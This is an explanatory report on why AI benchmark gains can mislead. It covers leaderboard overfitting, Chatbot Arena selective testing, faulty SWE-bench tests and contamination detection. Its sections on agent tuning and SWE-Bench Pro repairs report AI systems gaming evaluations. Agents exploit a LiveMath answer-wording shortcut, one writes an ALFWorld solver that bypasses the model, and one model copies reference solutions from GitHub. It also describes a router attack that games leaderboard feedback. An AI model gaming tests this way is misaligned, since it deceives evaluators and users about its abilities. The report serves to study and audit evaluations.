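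The closest analysis covered the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy. Public and private scores were nearly equal in all but one, where the data had not been split properly at random. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps were at most about one point in the four competitions with the most submissions. In one of those four, the best entries did slightly better on the private items. The largest, with 35,247 submissions, showed almost no gap.

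A competition's average public score across all submissions typically differed from its average private score by less than 2 points, and was higher about as often as it was lower. Five competitions had larger gaps. One was the competition with the faulty split. Another had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so they were far from independent. The other three had small test sets, with 90 public items in one and 100 and 209 private items in the other two.

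Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often random splitting alone would produce gaps as large as those they saw. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. But even a tiny gap is statistically significant on a test with hundreds of thousands of items, and most of these gaps were too small to matter. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic about the same platform, concluding that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps, which show that such cases exist but not that they are common.

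Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. DeepSWE and the reviewed version of SWE-bench are both far smaller, so in size they are closer to Kaggle's outliers than to its typical competitions.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania and colleagues, 2019) offers similarity between models as another explanation for the mild results. If competing models make mostly the same mistakes, testing a thousand of them creates far fewer opportunities for a lucky result than testing a thousand unrelated models would. By the paired formula, two models that score 80% on 10,000 items and disagree on only 5% of them have a standard error of 0.2 points on their difference, against 0.6 if their mistakes were unrelated. This similarity may partly explain why the order of models on ImageNet held up so well on fresh photographs. It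 is less reassuring about models that different companies have trained on different data, because their mistakes may overlap less.

### Benchmarks that publish many scores

Kaggle shows each participant one number per submission, but language model benchmarks often publish a score for every category, and users weight the categories as they like. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) found that this weakens the protection the Ladder offers.

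Many models can set records when users weight the categories differently. Suppose three models arrive in turn, scoring 90 and 10 in two categories, then 60 and 60, then 10 and 90. With equal weights, only the second model improves on the first. But for a user who cares only about the second category, the third model is far ahead, so it also sets a record. With more categories, the number of possible records grows exponentially, and each announced record reveals a little more about the hidden items.

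Allouah and Duchi proved how many test items this requires in the worst case. For any fixed number of categories, the test has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of categories exceeds a constant multiple of that logarithm, it has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. A similar requirement holds even if the leaderboard reveals only which model is approximately best.

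Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four real benchmarks. The attacker built "routers", each of which sends every prompt to one of two existing language models at random. It used the leaderboard's feedback to choose which routers to keep, then combined them by majority vote. They tested one kind of leaderboard that showed only new records in the overall score, and another that showed a router's category scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good in every category and better in one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other three benchmarks. They repeated each attack 250 times.

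| Benchmark | Score gap, category feedback | Score gap, overall feedback | False winners, category feedback | False winners, overall feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

The score gap is the largest difference, in points, between the best published score and the best score on held-out items. One trial in ten had a larger gap than the figure shown. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. No final router came first on the held-out items in any trial.

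Nobody develops models this way, and Allouah and Duchi don't establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their result mainly limits how far the Kaggle evidence extends. That evidence comes from large tests with one public score, so it may not apply to a small benchmark that publishes scores for ten categories.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, has no fixed set of questions. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using a method similar to chess ratings. A model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 52% for a 17-point lead.

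Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some companies tested many variants privately and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. No academic laboratory tested variants privately.

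How much this inflated the scores is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper reports both a rise of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and a rise of about 50 from testing 20. They also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and that the difference between the two identical copies was within their margins of error. It estimates that scores are inflated by about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that this inflation fades as new votes come in.

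Arithmetic supports the smaller figure, at least for luck alone. Against evenly matched opponents and without ties, the standard error of an Arena score is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. After 3,000 votes that is 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. Luck would add 100 points to the best of ten identical variants only if each had about 30 votes or fewer. The operators are also right that fresh votes remove this kind of inflation, since every new vote is in effect a new test item. A fixed benchmark has no such remedy. In the same reply, however, the operators concede some of the criticism and plan to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer tested more than ten variants at once.

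The identical copies illustrate selection even though the difference between their scores is within the noise. A company that submitted both and published the higher score would have moved up several places without improving its model.

Luck is probably the smaller problem, because real variants differ and private testing lets a company find the one that voters like most. The operators consider this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models, but that depends on whether voters' taste matches what other users need. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. On a set of 500 Arena prompts, with a language model as the judge, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that this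 was a fixed set of prompts without human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the live ranking would change. It does show that a model can improve a lot on one style of test while its score on another barely changes.

The Llama 4 release went further than selection, because the version of Maverick tested on the Arena was not the one Meta released. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that this experimental version reached second place. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows language models, quotes the Arena operators' statement that Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

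Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in remarks that Willison also quotes that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Standard errors could not have revealed this, so a reader had to check whether the model in the table was the one Meta had released.

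### When agents do the tuning

AI agents can now try more versions of a model's harness than human developers can, reading the logs of failed attempts and keeping whatever raises the score. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where the gains from this process come from. They ran three such systems on 11 models and four benchmarks, in 25 combinations, without changing the models. In each combination, an agent repeatedly edited the harness to improve performance on a "search set" of tasks, and the system kept the version that scored best.

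They first tested whether each gain exceeded chance, using a paired bootstrap. This method repeatedly redraws the tasks at random, keeps each task's two results together, and checks how much the gain varies. Four of the 25 gains failed the test. Ding and colleagues split the other 21 into three parts:

- Extra computation: the old harness's improvement when it gets as much computation as the new one, for example by answering ten times and taking the majority.
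- Overfitting: the new harness's loss when an agent, under human review, disables the shortcuts it has found in the code and prompts.
- Remainder: whatever is left, which is an upper limit on general improvement.

On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 cases.

LiveMath is a multiple-choice test of research mathematics. In its search set, 21 of the 35 questions included an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. The option with this wording was right every time, and all three systems independently discovered this shortcut. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, one agent wrote a 503-line program that solved every search task without calling the language model.

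These percentages do not predict how much of a gain would survive on fresh items. Ding and colleagues count any exploitation of a benchmark's construction as overfitting, and fresh items made by the same procedure often share that construction. On ALFWorld, the gains on held-out tasks were nearly as large as on the search set, although most of them came from shortcuts. On LiveMath, the smallest model's new harness correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had the telltale option, but only 22 of the other 71. Extra computation also helps on new tasks. The part of a gain attributed to neither shortcuts nor extra computation, however, may not survive. In two of the SWE-bench cases, Ding and colleagues found no contribution from either, yet the new harness did worse than the old one on held-out tasks.

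Held-out results are more direct evidence of shrinkage. Outside ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on held-out tasks in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in 8. Choosing the harness on a separate validation set raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in the other 6.

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, asked a similar question about agent skills, which are instructions or code that an agent loads before starting a task. They tested six methods of writing skills on six benchmarks, always with the same model. Of the 36 finished skills, 21 improved performance on the training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on new test tasks, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none.

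The test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, so a single task could move a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. Even if no skill had overfitted, this noise would make about half of them appear to lose part of their gain, but 16 of 21 did. The skills are not independent of one another, so this is only suggestive evidence of overfitting. Piao and colleagues measured every gain against the same agent without a skill, so harder test tasks do not explain the losses. On a spreadsheet benchmark, that agent scored 15 points lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks, while agents with skills scored 17.5 to 30 points lower.

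The contents of the skills make overfitting more plausible. One method had an instruction to create a summary file when the task requires one, and changed it to apply to every task. After this change, the training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5. An earlier edit in the same run, which added general checks of the output files, raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10. The size of the training gain was therefore a poor guide to the value of an edit.

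### What to ask the developer

An evaluator first needs to know how many versions the developer scored on the test, including prompts, harness settings and abandoned checkpoints. Multiplying the standard error by the figure for that number of variants gives a rough ceiling on what luck could have added. The ceiling does not apply to an agent that reads the logs of individual tasks, because it can also raise its score by learning the quirks of those tasks.

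A comparison also depends on how many times each model was run and whether the published score is the average or the best of those runs. Both models should have been run the same number of times and scored the same way. If the old model's score is the average of five runs and the new model's is the best of five, the new model will usually score higher even if it is no better.

It also helps to know who chose the reported version and on which data. If the developer chose it on separate items and then ran the test once, selection adds nothing to the score. Choosing it on the test itself can inflate the score, but an outside evaluator can correct much of this by running the version customers get on items not used in the selection.

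## Checking whether the test scores the right thing

More items and more runs reduce the random error in a score, but they don't fix a scoring rule that marks correct work as wrong or wrong work as correct. Coding benchmarks offer good evidence on this problem because anyone can rerun their tests, and several groups have audited the most popular ones task by task. These groups found faults in a large share of the tasks, and while some faults lower scores, others raise them.

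### How hidden tests grade a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. A project's users open "issues" to report bugs or request features. A developer then submits a pull request, a proposed code change that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

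The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch, the changes it makes to the code, has to pass the tests that the original fix made pass, as well as regression tests, which check that existing features still work. There are usually dozens of regression tests, but in 60% of tasks only one test checks the fix itself.

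The developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, whose details they already knew. A test may therefore require something that isn't in the issue, and fail a correct patch that works differently. It may also check too little and pass an incorrect patch.

A little algebra shows what this does to a gain. Let q be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, r the share of its correct patches that the tests reject, and w the share of its wrong patches that they accept. Then

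score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)w.

If r and w are the same for two models, subtracting one score from the other gives

measured gain = (1 − r − w) × true gain.

If the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 20% of wrong ones, a true gain of 10 points appears as 7. Faults that affect both models equally therefore make progress look smaller than it is. Faults that affect them unequally can show a gain where there is none. Suppose both models truly solve 60% of the tasks, but the newer one knows some of the details that the tests require and the tasks leave out, so the tests reject only 5% of its correct patches. It scores 65% and the older model 62%. Those three points would disappear on fresh tasks whose missing details neither model knows.

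### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the 500-task version that developers had already screened for such faults. By early 2026 the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

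The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- Narrow tests (35.5%) insist on a particular implementation. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A working solution that uses another name fails immediately.
- Wide tests (18.8%) check for things that the description doesn't request. One pull request had fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.
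- Miscellaneous faults account for the other 5.1%.

OpenAI chose to audit only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't estimate the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. The choice of problems also made the audit unlikely to find tests that let wrong patches pass.

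Some models had information that was missing from the problem descriptions. In one problem from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its written reasoning includes a note that Django may have added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, apparently drawn from the release notes. An equally skilled model without that information could have fixed the described problem and still failed the tests.

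This problem was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Together they are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Recall on these problems added at most that much to GPT-5.2's score, because the model may have guessed some of the missing details or inferred them from the surrounding code.

OpenAI also looked for direct evidence of exposure by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the reference fix, or specific wording from the problem description, for at least some tasks. Gemini produced the description and the fix, including the correct line numbers, when given only a task's ID. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word.

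This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI published selected examples instead of a count, and a model may recite a fix that it could also have worked out. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### Why lower scores on SWE-Bench Pro were not a replication

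Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder than SWE-bench Verified and less likely to appear in training data. They chose projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and excluded trivial fixes. The reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, whereas 161 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems need changes to only one or two lines. In early tests, leading models solved about 23% of the new tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

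The 47-point fall could be due entirely to harder tasks or partly to contamination, because SWE-Bench Pro did not follow the old procedure. It has longer tasks, more programming languages and more detailed instructions. Equal scores would have been just as uninformative, since contamination on the old tasks could have offset a difference in difficulty. Deng and colleagues set aside 858 private tasks that resemble the public ones but come from other projects. Comparing a model's scores on the public and private sets would come closer to a replication.

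OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this rise may come from looser limits on the models. The 23.3% matches the score that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with a cost limit of $2. At high effort, the same model scored 25.9% under that limit but 41.8% in their main results.

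In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks as well. An automated filter compared the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two reviews. In one, AI agents with access to each task's code investigated it several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so these figures exclude any faults the filter missed.

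Three of the four main types of fault can make correct work fail: overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two. The fourth type, tests that check too little, lets incomplete work pass. The engineers named it as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents did so for only 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. An audit that relies on AI agents may therefore miss many undeserved passes.

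Less than five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in a July 8 post, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' history. Its replacement, DeepSWE, consists of newly written tasks, but *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 prompts leave out necessary information.

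### What a repair changed

In October, researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed another 89, together 66% of the total. This may not contradict OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that control grading, for example to stop irrelevant tests from running. Another 119 mostly added a requirement that the tests already enforced but the instructions had left out.

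One of those tasks asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. Agents that followed the instructions reported an application as "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No model had solved the task until the engineers added the missing rule to the instructions. All five systems they then tried solved it. Each repair went ahead only if a second engineer, who had not seen the original task, wrote a passing solution from the new instructions alone.

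On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scores 87.2%. The faults in the old version may not explain all of the difference between these scores and those of earlier models, because the tested models are mostly newer, the clearer instructions make some tasks easier, and the models may have seen the public fixes in training. The scores do show that almost all the remaining tasks are solvable, so a strong model's failures on the old version are weak evidence of a limit to its ability.

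Dan and colleagues also found undeserved passes. One leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 points on the original benchmark, which is more than many reported gains between model generations.

### Faults push scores both ways

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified to measure how often wrong patches pass. They used a language model to write tests for code that the original tests never ran. They then had the model write wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. In one Django task, a password has to be text before the program hands it on. The original test tried only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would have failed if the password were a number.

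The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, or 19.78%. Scores fell by 14.56 points on average. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it behind the second-place agent, which fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which are harder, the average fall was 16.46 points, so harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests.

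The size of the correction depends on who writes the new tests. An earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average. Yu and colleagues found that their own tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected those tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the new tests for those 53 tasks reduces the average fall to 11.22 points.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for the opposite error. They asked two language models from different companies whether the tests would pass every reasonable fix that a competent developer could write from the description alone, and flagged the task if both answered no. This method caught 89% of tasks that human auditors had already identified as too strict, and flagged only 4% of tasks known to be fine. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro.

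A language model then loosened the tests for the flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would add 6.6 to 12 points to each of the top 30 scores. They treat this as an upper bound because loosening any test lets more patches pass. When they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and the patches they inspected were often incomplete fixes.

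The two corrections affect different patches, so in principle they can be added together. Subtracting about 15 points from the average score for undeserved passes and restoring about 9, the median in the second study, would lower scores by roughly 6 points. But some of the restored patches would probably fail the stronger tests, so the net drop could be larger.

Repairs to Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks in a computer's command line, mostly raised scores. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. In 16 of the 28, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve had been affected by changes outside the benchmark, such as a software package that had since moved on, and eight had problems such as too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one fault. These are some of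 the largest changes in pass rate, averaged across agents:

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The old tests for the first five tasks had often rejected valid solutions. In overfull-hbox, a broken setup had left the test without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted bad output. Averaged over all 89 tasks, the pass rate rose by about 4 points.

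Most gains remained after this repair. Across 19 combinations of model and harness, Buchanan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. The line relating new scores to old has a slope of 1.04, so a 10-point gain became 10.4 points on average. Individual comparisons were less stable. Claude Opus 4.6 in its developer's harness scored more than 7 points above the line and moved up three places, while the two weakest agents lost points.

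The time limit is also part of the scoring rule. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, a simpler harness for the benchmark. The gap closed when the model had up to 32 times as long to work, and GPT-5.4 mini's gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of the original lead came from speed, which matters much more to a user waiting for an answer than to one running agents overnight.

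### When the errors are larger than the gain

At the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, agents' scores are now so close that faults in the tests outweigh the differences between them. In November 2026, *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu) applied the corrected verdicts from the strengthened tests to the top 30 agents. Adjacent agents in the top ten typically differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two tasks. The share of an agent's passing patches that the stronger tests reject varies between agents with a spread of about 2 points, more than chance would produce.

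Correcting the verdicts reverses the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs of agents with different scores. Removing the same share of passes at random also reverses about 8, so the corrected order of close neighbours is no more reliable than the published one. The correction does help to separate a leading group, reducing the number of agents statistically indistinguishable from the leader from 23 to five. Dong and colleagues calculate that their test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.3 points on this benchmark, so a reported gain of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

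Faulty tasks only partly explain why the leaders are so close. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the top ten agents all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, leaving 164 that can distinguish between them. They argue that the shared failures are not simply broken tasks, because the human reviewers who screened the benchmark estimated less than 15 minutes of work for only 14% of them, compared with 49% of the tasks that all ten solve.

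Strict tests may still cause many of those failures. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 85% of the tasks that no top-30 agent solves. At every level of difficulty, agents solved flagged tasks far less often than unflagged ones. A long task leaves more details unspecified that a test might require, so a task can easily be both hard and faulty.

### Auditing a sample

An evaluator can check a particular gain without auditing the whole benchmark. It takes each model's patches and test logs, and someone who can judge the work:

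1. Check the grading first. The reference solution should pass and an empty patch should fail. Run both in a clean copy of the environment, where nothing the agent changed outside its patch can affect the grade.
2. List the tasks on which the two models got different results, since these produce the whole measured gain. Review all of them if possible, or a random sample from each direction. Add some tasks that both passed and some that both failed, where the tests may be hiding a real difference.
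3. For each failure, ask whether a competent developer could have written this patch as a correct answer to the instructions. If so, the test is too strict.
4. For each pass, try the patch on cases that the instructions cover but the tests do not. Read the agent's log for copied solutions, and for names or values that it could not have learned from the task.
5. Hide from the reviewers which model wrote each patch, and have a second person check the faults they report. AI judges can do the first reading, but a person should also examine some of the tasks they clear.
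6. Recalculate the gain, applying every correction to both models.

Suppose the newer model solves 40 of 500 tasks that the older one fails, and the older one solves 15 that the newer one fails. The reported gain is 5 points. If reviewers find that the two models' patches are equally good or equally bad on 12 of the 40 tasks and 3 of the 15, the gain falls to (28 − 12)/500, or 3.2 points. Engineers repairing SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks. At that pace, reviewing all 55 tasks would take about 110 hours, but a sample of as few as 20 may be enough to show that the newer model's extra passes depend on details it wasn't given.

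## Finding out whether the model has seen the test

Reading patches one by one can show that a model had information its task left out, but it is slow. Other methods check for exposure across a whole benchmark. An evaluator can choose among them based on whether they have access to the training data, to the probabilities the model assigns to text, or only to its output. A few methods work only if the benchmark's maker took a precaution before publishing it.

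A positive result from any of these methods is evidence that the model has seen the test items, but not that its score is too high. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a paper on detection methods, cites earlier work showing that a model can memorise test items without using them in its answers.

### Searching the training data

The oldest method is to search for runs of words that a test item shares with the training data. OpenAI used it on GPT-3 in 2020, with runs of up to 13 words. The company had tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Other teams chose different run lengths and cleaned the text differently, so, as Braun notes, their results are not directly comparable.

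Search tools have since grown to the scale of the web. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of text, using a data structure that biologists use to search genomes. They then looked up test items from 24 benchmarks, up to 1,000 from each. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and calculated

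share found = pieces that occur anywhere in the text / all pieces.

They called an item "dirty" if this share was at least 80% and clean if it was below 20%.

By this rule, 27.7% of the questions in MMLU and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a school science test, were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text for training language models. A language model then checked the matching documents and classified 82.6% of all the dirty items in this collection as appearing with the correct answer, in the benchmark's own format. For example, one MMLU question about giving customers longer to pay was on a web page with all four options and the answer underneath. Benchmark items reach the web when papers and blogs quote them as examples or quiz sites copy them, and some benchmarks took their questions from the web.

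These percentages can overstate contamination. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues looked up the passage instead of the question, so their highest figure, 40.1% for SQuAD, may reflect little more than SQuAD's use of Wikipedia passages. Very short questions can match by accident, as "Where do you buy vegetables?" did in an unrelated dialogue. The rates also vary between collections. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had 5.5% dirty items in one web crawl from early 2025 and 0.8% in another.

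Rewording test items defeats filters that look for matching word sequences. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on reworded items that passed such filters raised the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, small even for 2023, to GPT-4's level.

A search by meaning can catch some reworded test items. It retrieves the training texts closest in content to each test item, and a person or a language model judges whether they pose the same problem. This requires the training data, which few developers publish. Without it, an evaluator can search only public web text. A match there means the model may have seen the item, but the developer may not have used that text or may have filtered the item out. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because the developer may have used other sources.

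### Measuring how familiar the text is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the word fragment in which it reads and writes. Its loss on a text of T tokens is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens),

so a low loss means that the text was easy to predict. Training lowers the loss on the training text, and an unusually low loss on test items may therefore be a trace of exposure. It may also mean that the items are formulaic, or resemble much else on the web. Refined versions compare the loss with another model's, or with the loss on slightly altered copies of the item, or count only the least expected tokens.

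These tests need only the model's probabilities, not its training data, but they work badly. Braun cites Duan and colleagues, who tried them on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The tests were barely better than chance at telling training text from held-out text of the same kind. One likely reason is that the models were trained on most of the text only about once. Some earlier tests succeeded because the training texts were older than the comparison texts, and Das and colleagues could tell the two groups apart without using the model.

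Weak signals are more useful when added up over a whole benchmark. A careful test by Oren and colleagues uses the order of the items. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the benchmark should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. Against 99 random shuffles, the published order has a 1% chance of ranking first by luck. A positive result is good evidence that the model trained on the items in their published order. The test misses rewordings, copies in another order or format, and items that appeared separately in the training data.

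Looking inside the model has not helped much so far. Braun trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, to separate suspect items from comparable unseen ones. The classifiers found no contamination, even in models whose makers had deliberately trained them on test items. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the method's correction. If a detector misses known contamination, its failure to find any in another model is little evidence that the model is clean.

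### Asking the model to finish an item

Anyone who can prompt a model can give it the first half of a test question and check whether it produces the second half word for word. A variant is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model for the missing text. This is a better check because a model can work out the right answer but has little to help it guess the exact wording of a wrong one. OpenAI used more elaborate questioning of the same kind to show that three models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified.

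If an evaluator supplies half of a long, unusual passage from a test item and the model completes it exactly, that is strong evidence that the model has seen the item before. An exact match is weaker evidence when the passage is short or predictable, because the model may be able to guess the rest. Failure to complete the item proves little, because the model may have learned the answer without being able to quote the question, or later training may have taught it not to recite text.

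### Test items that were not in the prompt

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, largely removes the guessing problem by counting only test items that appear nowhere in the prompt. It concerns base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants and just continue whatever text they receive. Evaluators usually show such a model several solved examples and then a test question, and cut off the output after the answer. When the researchers let the output continue, some models wrote further questions from the same test, in order, with the correct answers.

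HumanEval, for example, consists of 164 short programming problems. When given problem 66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it, then wrote out problems 67 to 70, each with its description and the benchmark's own solution. It also reproduced the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble" in problem 67.

The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all of its options or its accompanying passage, and the reference answer within one generated item. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no rewording. For programming problems, the code had to match the benchmark's own solution, so other working programs did not count.

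For some benchmarks, the table compares the recited share with the highest share of dirty items that Xu and colleagues found in any of four web collections. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Dirty in web text, at most | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.6 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
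| GSM8K | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 27.7 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| MATH-500 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande | 0.0 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

The two kinds of evidence hardly match. ERNIE reproduces nearly all of HumanEval, which is almost absent from the web collections, but only a few questions from ARC-Challenge, the most widespread of these tests online. Stray copies on web pages are therefore a poor explanation for ERNIE's results. Its training data more likely contained the test files themselves, since it reproduces items in the order of the test set. The output doesn't show whether someone included those files on purpose.

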